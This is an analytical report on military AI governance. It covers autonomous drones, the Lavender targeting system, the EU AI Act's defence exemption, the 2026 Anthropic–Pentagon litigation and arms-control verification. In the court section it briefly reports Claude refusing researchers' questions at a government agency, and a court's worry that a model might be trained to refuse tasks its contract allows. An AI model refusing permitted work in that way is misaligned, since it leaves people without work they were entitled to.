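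Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the same analysis, they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements are hard to reconcile, though differing definitions probably explain part of the conflict. Bondar and Mande use "end-to-end" for a drone that also plans its own route and decides how to strike. A drone can count as autonomous under the directive without doing either.

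Even investigators with good access to a battlefield may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose a target. The crater looks the same in either case, and a drone that explodes usually destroys its own records. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

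Both armies also avoid jamming without relying on autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't block the cable's signal, so the pilot can steer until impact. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but it keeps these drones in the semi-autonomous category.

It does not solve the shortage of soldiers, however. Bondar and Mande count three to six people involved in a typical strike by a single first-person-view drone, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. An army short of soldiers has reason to let one person supervise many drones, whether or not the enemy is jamming them. Other armed forces are also interested in autonomy, and the United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent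 of Russian casualties. Most of those drones probably had a pilot.

### Crossing a tier by software update

A drone with terminal guidance already carries a camera and a processor that controls its motors. Many versions also run a program that finds vehicles in the picture and draws boxes around them to help the pilot choose. In the semi-autonomous version, the program waits for the pilot to confirm a box. An engineer could make the drone autonomous by having it choose the highest-scoring box when the pilot doesn't respond. Making that version reliable would be much harder than making it work, but an army under attack may accept an unreliable one.

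A change in the degree of human control is not visible on a drone's airframe. An inspector could confirm that the drone has no processor capable of recognising targets, but a rule banning such processors would also forbid ordinary terminal guidance. To determine how much control a person has over a drone, the inspector would need to read the program on that particular drone and know that nobody would replace it afterwards.

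The American directive requires a new senior review if a change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings takes the weapon substantially outside what the officials approved. Commanders need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon or use it beyond its exemption. Engineers must retest software after changes to check that its safety features still work.

These rules are better than anything in the UN text, but the Pentagon decides for itself what "substantially" means. Its directive also requires proof that autonomous weapons "can be reprogrammed with sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behaviour. That is sensible, because a weapon that misidentifies ambulances should not take months to fix. But the same fast reprogramming can also move a weapon into a different category overnight.

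In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Faster approval is relatively safe for counter-drone weapons because they mostly shoot at machines. But for weapons that run on software, whether an update gets a new safety review depends largely on who decides if the change is material.

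### When a person approves each strike

An army can use software to select most of its targets without having any autonomous weapons. If a program recommends a building and an officer approves the strike, the bomb that hits it is semi-autonomous at most. The directive expressly allows semi-autonomous weapons to suggest targets to operators and rank those already selected, and it sets no minimum time for the officer to consider a strike before approving it. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons.

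The most detailed account of such a system comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for the magazine +972 and the website Local Call in April 2024. They described Lavender, a program that rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army had checked a sample and found the program right about 90 per cent of the time. After that check, one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

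If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Checking all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A person approved these targets, but checking only a target's sex can't find most of the program's mistakes.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one. It said its systems help analysts compare intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal requirements. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't check their account against military records. Still, six people with direct experience gave fairly consistent descriptions, and officers under pressure could neglect careful checks even when a rule requires them.

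Less is known about the American campaign against Iran in 2026. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, The Washington Post reported that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer checking each one, because many teams could have worked at once and some targets may have come from plans made before the war.

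A strike during the war hit an elementary school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. It is not clear whether AI had any part in choosing the target, and officers working without AI have also struck schools and hospitals by mistake.

The Pentagon said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The statement does not address how thoroughly people check the AI's recommendations. The same report describes a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April without an announcement, that foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision also warns that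 relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

Bondar and Mande want to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that directs an attack. This would cover a program that sends drones to targets by itself, even if each drone only follows orders. It would not cover Lavender or the American chatbot, because the definition would still apply only when no further human intervention is needed, and an officer's approval is an intervention, however brief. In a letter about the update to the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent friendly fire involving targeting-recommendation systems as well as autonomous weapons.

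A better rule for these systems would govern the approval itself. States could require the officer to consult a source the program did not use, or limit how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. They could also record how often officers reject recommendations, since an officer who never rejects one is probably adding little. The UN draft once required a person to verify targets that AI had identified, but negotiators removed this requirement in September 2026 at the insistence of the United States and Russia, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*.

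### People inside the target

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow autonomous weapons that target vehicles, even with people inside. A tank usually has a crew of three or four, and a drone that attacks tanks will kill some of them even if its software has no category for human beings. Soldiers walking beside the tank or riding on it are in similar danger.

This is less inconsistent than it sounds for a tank in battle, because the crew are lawful targets while they fight and the tank is good evidence of who is inside, though not of whether they are trying to surrender.

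Smaller vehicles are much weaker evidence that a target is military. Russian troops in Ukraine often attack on motorcycles or in civilian cars. A drone that targets motorcycles is in effect targeting their riders, and a rider may be a farmer rather than a soldier. If the rule allowed any "vehicle" as a target, an army could comply with the ban on targeting people and still use autonomous weapons against most soldiers who weren't on foot.

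One solution would allow autonomous attacks only on objects without people in them, such as missiles, drones and unattended radars. Ship-defence guns could still shoot at missiles, but shells and drones that search for tanks would become illegal, and few armies would agree to that. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature is more realistic. It would allow attacks on tanks but not on cars and motorcycles. Some people who could have surrendered to a human attacker would still die, though states could reduce that number by requiring a person to approve strikes on crewed vehicles whenever the communications link works.

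The American directive also leaves the question open. Its exemptions for defensive weapons cover only "materiel targets", but it doesn't specify whether a truck with a driver counts as materiel. Presumably a ship's gun may shoot at an attacking aircraft with a pilot in it.

### Can an army audit itself?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can answer many of these worries by pointing to limits built into the software. An engineer can program a drone to attack only inside a marked area, only for ten minutes and only when it recognises one of a few types of target. The directive already requires weapons to stay within the time and area their commander intended, and to stop or request instructions if they can't. The army can test these limits before fielding the weapon and again after each update, without showing its code to a rival.

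Some of these limits would work better than others. A time limit needs only a clock, which jamming doesn't affect. An area limit requires the drone to track its position, and in Ukraine jammers also block satellite navigation, so a drone may have to compare the ground below with a stored map. A limit on target types depends on the accuracy of the recognition software, which enemies will try to fool with decoys and camouflage. Keeping records is also difficult, since a one-way drone destroys its memory on impact and may be unable to transmit anything first.

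An army has selfish reasons to enforce such limits. Uncontrolled weapons can kill its own soldiers, and Gallego warned that an incident abroad could lead the United States to lose access to bases or airspace. These reasons are stronger when the likely victims are friendly troops or allies than when they are enemy civilians.

The best recent evidence on self-auditing comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. It surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least the first steps to follow the department's six principles for responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements didn't align with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously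 monitor the system after it entered service. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo that is less binding than the directive. The GAO works for Congress, not the Pentagon, so its survey supports national oversight as well as warning about it. Even so, software limits can protect civilians only if someone keeps checking that they are switched on.

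## Military exemptions and limits written into contracts

Laws on civilian AI usually exempt military uses. The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed of these laws, sorts systems into tiers from banned to unregulated but excludes military uses entirely. In the United States, some of the most specific limits on military use of general AI models have been clauses in suppliers' contracts. In 2026 the government tried to remove those clauses. Anthropic refused to drop two of them, and the two courts that heard the dispute reached opposite results.

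### What the AI Act leaves out

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends more on the purpose of the use than on the user. It applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it also covers a private contractor working for an army.

Suppose a company makes software that compares faces on street cameras with a list of wanted people, and sells it to a police force. The Act bans the police from running it live in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Even then, they normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The software also falls in the Act's high-risk tier, so the company will have to test it, document it and design it for human oversight. As a rule, two people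 will have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

If the company then sells the same program to an army for use in war, none of this applies to the army. The Act's preamble also covers less tidy cases:

| What happens | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company markets one product to both police and armies | Yes, and the company must comply, but the army's own use stays outside |
| The police hand their copy to the army | Not to the army's use |
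| The army lends its copy to the police for a football match | Yes, and the police must make sure that the software complies |

The hardest cases involve national security, which the Act doesn't define. The Act covers law enforcement but not national security, and a counter-terrorism unit can plausibly claim to be doing either. A government that wanted to use live face recognition at a protest could relabel the operation as national security and avoid the ban without changing the software.

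The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence completely, as the Council's founding statute does. Governments also need not apply it to national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law, including human rights law, and their own democratic institutions. That condition mostly restates duties governments already have, but it makes it harder to argue that no law applies to security agencies.

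### Why governments wanted the exclusion

The EU's legal reason for the exemption is that its founding treaties leave national security to each member state. The Act's preamble adds that international humanitarian law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. There were also political reasons. The European Commission's first draft in 2021 excluded only military systems, and national governments, including France, pressed for the wider wording. An army doesn't want to describe its target-recognition software to a civilian regulator when it can't expect Russia to be as open.

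Civil liberties groups such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law objected mainly to the national security part of the EU AI Act's exemption. International humanitarian law is a weak justification for that part because it applies in armed conflict, and an intelligence service that scans its own citizens' messages usually isn't in one. Human rights law still applies, but it has no equivalent of the Act's testing and documentation duties.

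The exclusion may also be legally narrower than it looks. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU law simply by invoking national security. The case concerned phone and internet companies required to pass data to British intelligence agencies, and the court distinguished duties imposed on companies from what a state does by itself. The precedent would therefore help a challenge involving a private supplier more than one involving software an agency wrote in-house.

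### Developers loosen their own rules

Between 2024 and 2026, developers relaxed most of their own rules on military use. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. That December, it announced a partnership with Anduril to help shoot down drones.

Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one of the models. Meta said this broke its licence, but it could do little about copies it no longer controlled. Within days it announced an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

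In 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It removed both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. The new principles still mention human oversight, international law and human rights, but they do not rule out building weapons.

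Anthropic also loosened its rules. In June 2024 it began to let selected agencies use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence, while keeping its bans on weapons and malicious hacking. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon also permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

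### What the Pentagon and Anthropic demanded

The court's order gives the fullest public account of the dispute, and most of the facts below were undisputed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

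Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. It considered Claude too unreliable to run lethal weapons by itself, an objection that better models might remove. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written with AI in mind. For example, American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements from commercial data brokers, and AI makes it much easier to combine these records into a profile of almost anyone.

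Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February but offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

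The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, sent Anthropic new contract language and told Amodei they were "very close".

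Michael warned in an assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim, because Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government argued instead that the company might hide something in a future version. Michael also said that in a December meeting Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to phone for permission before making an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, it is the strongest fact on the government's side, since officers can't plan an operation that depends on a company's answer to a phone call.

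### Two courts, two statutes

The government had used two different procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
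| Procedures that the Pentagon skipped | Could have changed the outcome | Made no difference |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair hearing. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose a government-wide ban and a boycott.

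The appeals court in Washington split two to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why" (Huamani, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The dissenting judge read this law, like the other one, as requiring malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

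The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains most of the conflict between the two rulings, and the appeals court said it did not disagree with the California ruling. But the two courts also judged some of the same evidence differently. The majority in Washington relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin described what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and said Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

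On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because, since 2018, it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

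For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in their other business. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), a contractor has to remove Claude only once a contracting officer directs it to in writing.

### What the rivals accepted

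OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement contained the same two principles. The parts OpenAI published let the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's own directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, the clause adds little to existing limits on autonomous weapons.

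After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance terms by adding a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. OpenAI also supplies its models only through the cloud and keeps its own safety filters running, so it may be able to block some forbidden uses that Anthropic could not. OpenAI says later changes in the law would not loosen the contract. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". Outsiders can't judge who is right without the full contract.

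Other companies reportedly accepted similar or looser terms. According to Axios, xAI agreed in February 2026 to allow all lawful uses in classified systems. The Information reported in April that under Google's contract, its models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that Google had no right to veto lawful operations. If so, the wording is closer to a warning than a ban.

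### How well a contract works as a limit

A contract can clearly forbid a use and still be almost impossible to enforce. Anthropic, for example, cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The government version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot intervene. The company would probably learn of a breach only from a leak, a whistleblower or the customer itself.

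Microsoft's contract terms led it to withdraw some services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, in 2025, but they didn't end the unit's surveillance. In August, The Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but the company said it does not look at customers' content, and it had not found the problem itself. After reviewing its business records, it cut off some of the unit's services in September. By then, The Guardian reported, the unit had moved the data and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

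A customer that can switch suppliers can escape any one supplier's limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI's deal soon proved him right. Only a common position among all the leading developers would prevent this displacement between suppliers. A supplier has more leverage while its product is clearly the best. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, the White House was discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its new model Mythos. News reports cited in the California order said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it.

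An "any lawful use" clause removes the contractual tier of restrictions but leaves the law in place, including international humanitarian law and the constitutional limits on searches. American law adds few specific limits on autonomous weapons. Many of the limits that do exist are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress.

A supplier could still train its model to refuse certain tasks, which would be harder for the customer to evade than a contract clause. But the appeals court treated this possibility as a security risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the ruling could let the government use the law against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason to keep its limits vague or propose none. In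 its request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly warns that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

### Elected officials or vendors?

The government mainly argues that accountable officials should decide, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, while Amodei was not elected. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said in April that control of the military belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, told the appeals court that a supplier's power to withhold important technology or set conditions on its use creates an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

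There are good reasons to object to companies setting limits on military use. A company's limits reflect the views of a few executives, who can remove them, as Google did. A different supplier might object to defending a particular ally or to a lawful operation already under way. Soldiers also need to know that their equipment will work. Anthropic itself accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

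But the argument doesn't show that a supplier must sell its product for every purpose. Anthropic offered to leave, and a government that disliked its terms could have bought from someone else, which is how Hegseth himself described the choice. Accountability is also weaker when the contracts and operations are secret, because voters can't punish a government for uses of AI they never hear about.

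Congress could write the limits into law, so that elected officials would set them. A statute against fully autonomous lethal weapons or AI-driven mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon even if it changed suppliers. Officers would also no longer depend on a company's permission. Congress would still need inspectors with access to classified systems, because suppliers can't see what happens on them.

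## Checking which tier a system belongs to and revising the tiers

Congress could give its own inspectors access to the Pentagon's classified systems, but governments rarely give a rival that kind of access. A tiered agreement between states therefore needs another way to determine a system's tier. It also needs a procedure for revising the tiers as technology changes, and agreement on who controls that procedure.

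### When military and civilian versions look alike

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated 24 weapon technologies on two dimensions to find out when this prevents arms control. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

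States need more inspection when a technology's two uses are hard to tell apart. Inspection is also riskier when a technology is widely used, because an inspector counting armed drones also sees the factories and bases that serve other drones. The 24 technologies produced 29 cases because some changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Modest prospects, with limited inspection or none: warships, aircraft, tanks |
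| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection: nuclear material, chemical weapons | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology, satellites after 1970 |

Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be distinguished from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. American negotiators asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Satellite cameras had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the changes in the rockets had their own effect.

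Satellites became harder to limit because, by the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and American negotiators couldn't prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

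The evidence for the dead zone is fairly thin, since it consists of five cases. States did reach an agreement in one of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, but Vaynman and Volpe count it in their theory's favour because the convention has serious verification problems. Their 24 technologies do not include AI, because they left out anything that is only a component of a weapon. They still expect AI to fall in the dead zone, since the signs of military use are hidden in code and much of the economy uses the same methods.

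### Where different AI applications fall

AI looks less uniform when its applications are rated separately. The ratings below are rough.

| Application | Telling military from civilian versions | Range of uses | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic guns that defend ships | Easy | Narrow | Long-range missiles |
| Models that design proteins or pathogens | Hard | Narrow in armies, wide in industry | Chemical weapons |
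| Training runs for the largest models | Hard, though the sites are easy to find | Few sites, many uses | Partly nuclear material, partly the dead zone |
| Target recognition on small drones | Hard | Wide | Dead zone |
| Software that could order a nuclear launch | Easy, since it has no civilian version | Narrow | None |

By Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions, nuclear launch software should be easy to regulate, but it is hard to tell a permitted military program from a forbidden one. Inspection is also risky despite the software's narrow use, because an inspector might learn how to disable it. Ship-defence guns pose a milder version of the identification problem. They are easy to recognise, but an observer can't tell whether the crew has switched them to automatic.

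For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe favour rules about outward behaviour, as Scharre and Lamberth do for uncrewed warships. But Vaynman and Volpe admit that other states could then respond only after a violation had done its damage. That delay may be tolerable when a drone enters forbidden airspace, but much less so when an AI system helps start a nuclear war.

### How much inspection a state can tolerate

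The danger of inspection also explains many failures outside the dead zone. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe it with a model of two countries. Country B has promised not to build a weapon, and country A watches for cheating. The main condition for B to keep its promise, leaving out a discount for future payoffs, is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, k is what the attempt costs B, and G is what B gains from having the weapon instead of being punished. τ is the chance that A detects an unfinished attempt, and S is the largest reward A can offer B for complying. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

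With the illustrative values S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, if λ is 0.2, the right side is 5 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so A has to detect at least 37.5 per cent of attempts. If B can convert a permitted system faster and λ rises to 0.3, A has to detect about 71 per cent. A drone that needs only new software to be converted would have a very high λ.

Inspections raise τ, but they may also show A where B is weak. At some level of openness, A would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. The two countries can agree on inspections only if A can detect enough cheating before B reaches that level. In the model, states would always reach a deal if inspections revealed only cheating, however tempting it was to cheat.

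Iraq's dispute with the United States is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared the United States would use these inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections Iraq allowed could not prove that the programmes had ended, and this lack of proof contributed to the war in 2003.

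Negotiators can reduce the problem by choosing a different activity to limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, slow and few, so inspectors can watch them without visiting many military bases. A state could assemble a bomb in a small space at almost any base, so inspectors would need access to all of them.

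Training a very large AI model takes months in a building full of specialised chips, which makes it similar to producing nuclear material. Adapting a finished model for a weapon is more like assembling the bomb. The comparison favours checks on training, but they would give less protection than checks on nuclear material do, because a state can copy a trained model as often as it likes but must make more material for each new bomb.

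The model also assumes that A never receives a false alarm. This is a significant simplification for AI, since many innocent activities look like forbidden ones, and frequent false accusations could cause a scheme to collapse even if nobody cheated.

### How many treaties have any oversight

Many arms agreements do without inspection. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, looked at 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University. They sorted the agreements into four levels:

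- Verified compliance: an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- Consultation: states can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- No oversight.

The lowest level had the most agreements, nearly 40 per cent of the total. The heading states that "40% of all regulated weapons" have no oversight, but the share of agreements doesn't give the share of weapons, because one agreement may cover several weapons and several agreements may cover the same one.

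Wan and colleagues also found that states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has since expired. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable.

They did the work at a two-day research event in April 2026, and the published article doesn't give the rules they used to classify each agreement. It lists the SALT talks as an achievement of independent inspection, although the SALT agreements relied on each side's own satellites. The difference between inspection and a state's own monitoring also affects how to read the 40 per cent, because an agreement without formal oversight may still be easy to check from outside, as the naval treaties partly were. Vaynman and Volpe found eight cases in which states limited a technology without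 cooperative monitoring because they could rely on their own intelligence.

### Making the difference visible

States can sometimes make a system easier to check by changing its design. SALT II took this approach to bombers, because satellite photographs don't show what an aircraft is for. In the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), an aircraft of a heavy bomber type counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to verify these features by its own means.

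The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers to refuel other aircraft. It agreed to modify them to set them apart from other bombers within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The changes had to affect what the aircraft could do, so a new coat of paint would not have been enough.

The rule was looser for existing heavy bombers. Those with long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from those without them. The US Air Force put rounded fairings at the wing roots of B-52s that carried these missiles. The fairings identified these aircraft, but removing a fairing is easier than rebuilding a bomb bay.

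SALT II also counted every pilotless aircraft of a type as a weapon carrier if either side had tested one of them for delivering weapons. Unarmed drones were exempt from the rules on cruise missiles only if they looked different from cruise missiles on the outside. Neither side was allowed to convert an unarmed drone into a long-range cruise missile.

This method had limits even in 1979. The Soviet Backfire bomber could perhaps reach the United States if it refuelled in flight, and nobody could tell from its visible features whether it would. The United States accepted a written assurance that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber intercontinental range. The two countries never ratified SALT II, but they honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

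A program has no outward shape, so a comparable difference for AI would have to be in the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests chips that can run a finished model but are very inefficient at training one. An inspector could then count the chips without checking what they were running. Some chips already specialise in running models, but not all of them are inefficient enough at training for this purpose.

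States could apply SALT II's rule about types to drones. If an army tested one drone that chose its own targets, every drone with the same camera and processor would count as autonomous. An observer might learn of the test without reading any code. But the rule would also cover drones that used the same hardware for ordinary terminal guidance, and an army could still test the software in a simulator, where nobody would see it.

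A cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from a program's code, would work more like the fairings on the B-52. It can show that a weapon contains the same program that inspectors approved, as long as the hardware reports the fingerprint accurately and can't run any other program, but it can't reveal what an unknown program does.

### What chips can show an inspector

Large training runs leave physical traces, because thousands of AI chips in one building draw a lot of power at a steady rate for weeks. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so 10,000 of them need around 14 megawatts. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they could perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about a month. An inspector who knew only the power consumption could therefore estimate the largest model anyone could have trained there.

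The inspector could not be sure from power use alone that anyone had trained a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulations, molecular research and financial modelling can produce similar patterns, and that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

More detailed signals from the chips can help distinguish training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can make this distinction with useful accuracy when a cloud company cooperates. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their training, and its accuracy falls when a developer spreads the work over several providers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job and compare the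 results. This would reveal a false description of the job but might expose the owner's data.

In the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, mainly to tell whether their owners were training new models or running existing ones. Secure mechanisms on the chips could later replace some of this access. The draft also relies on supply records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find undeclared chips.

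Nuclear inspection shows why undeclared sites matter. Baker found that an early system of safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb in the 1980s and early 1990s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments greatly strengthened the system afterward.

Even perfect monitoring of training can't show whether people use the finished model to sort medical records, write software or recommend targets. Monitoring compute can therefore help enforce a limit on a model's size, but it provides almost no evidence of compliance with limits on the domains in which it may be used.

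### Banning a purpose and listing chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, handles dual use by separating the ban from the lists that guide inspectors. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The types and quantities of a chemical must also fit the stated purpose, which gives inspectors something to measure. For example, a laboratory may keep a few grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks, but a tonne would be hard to justify for that purpose.

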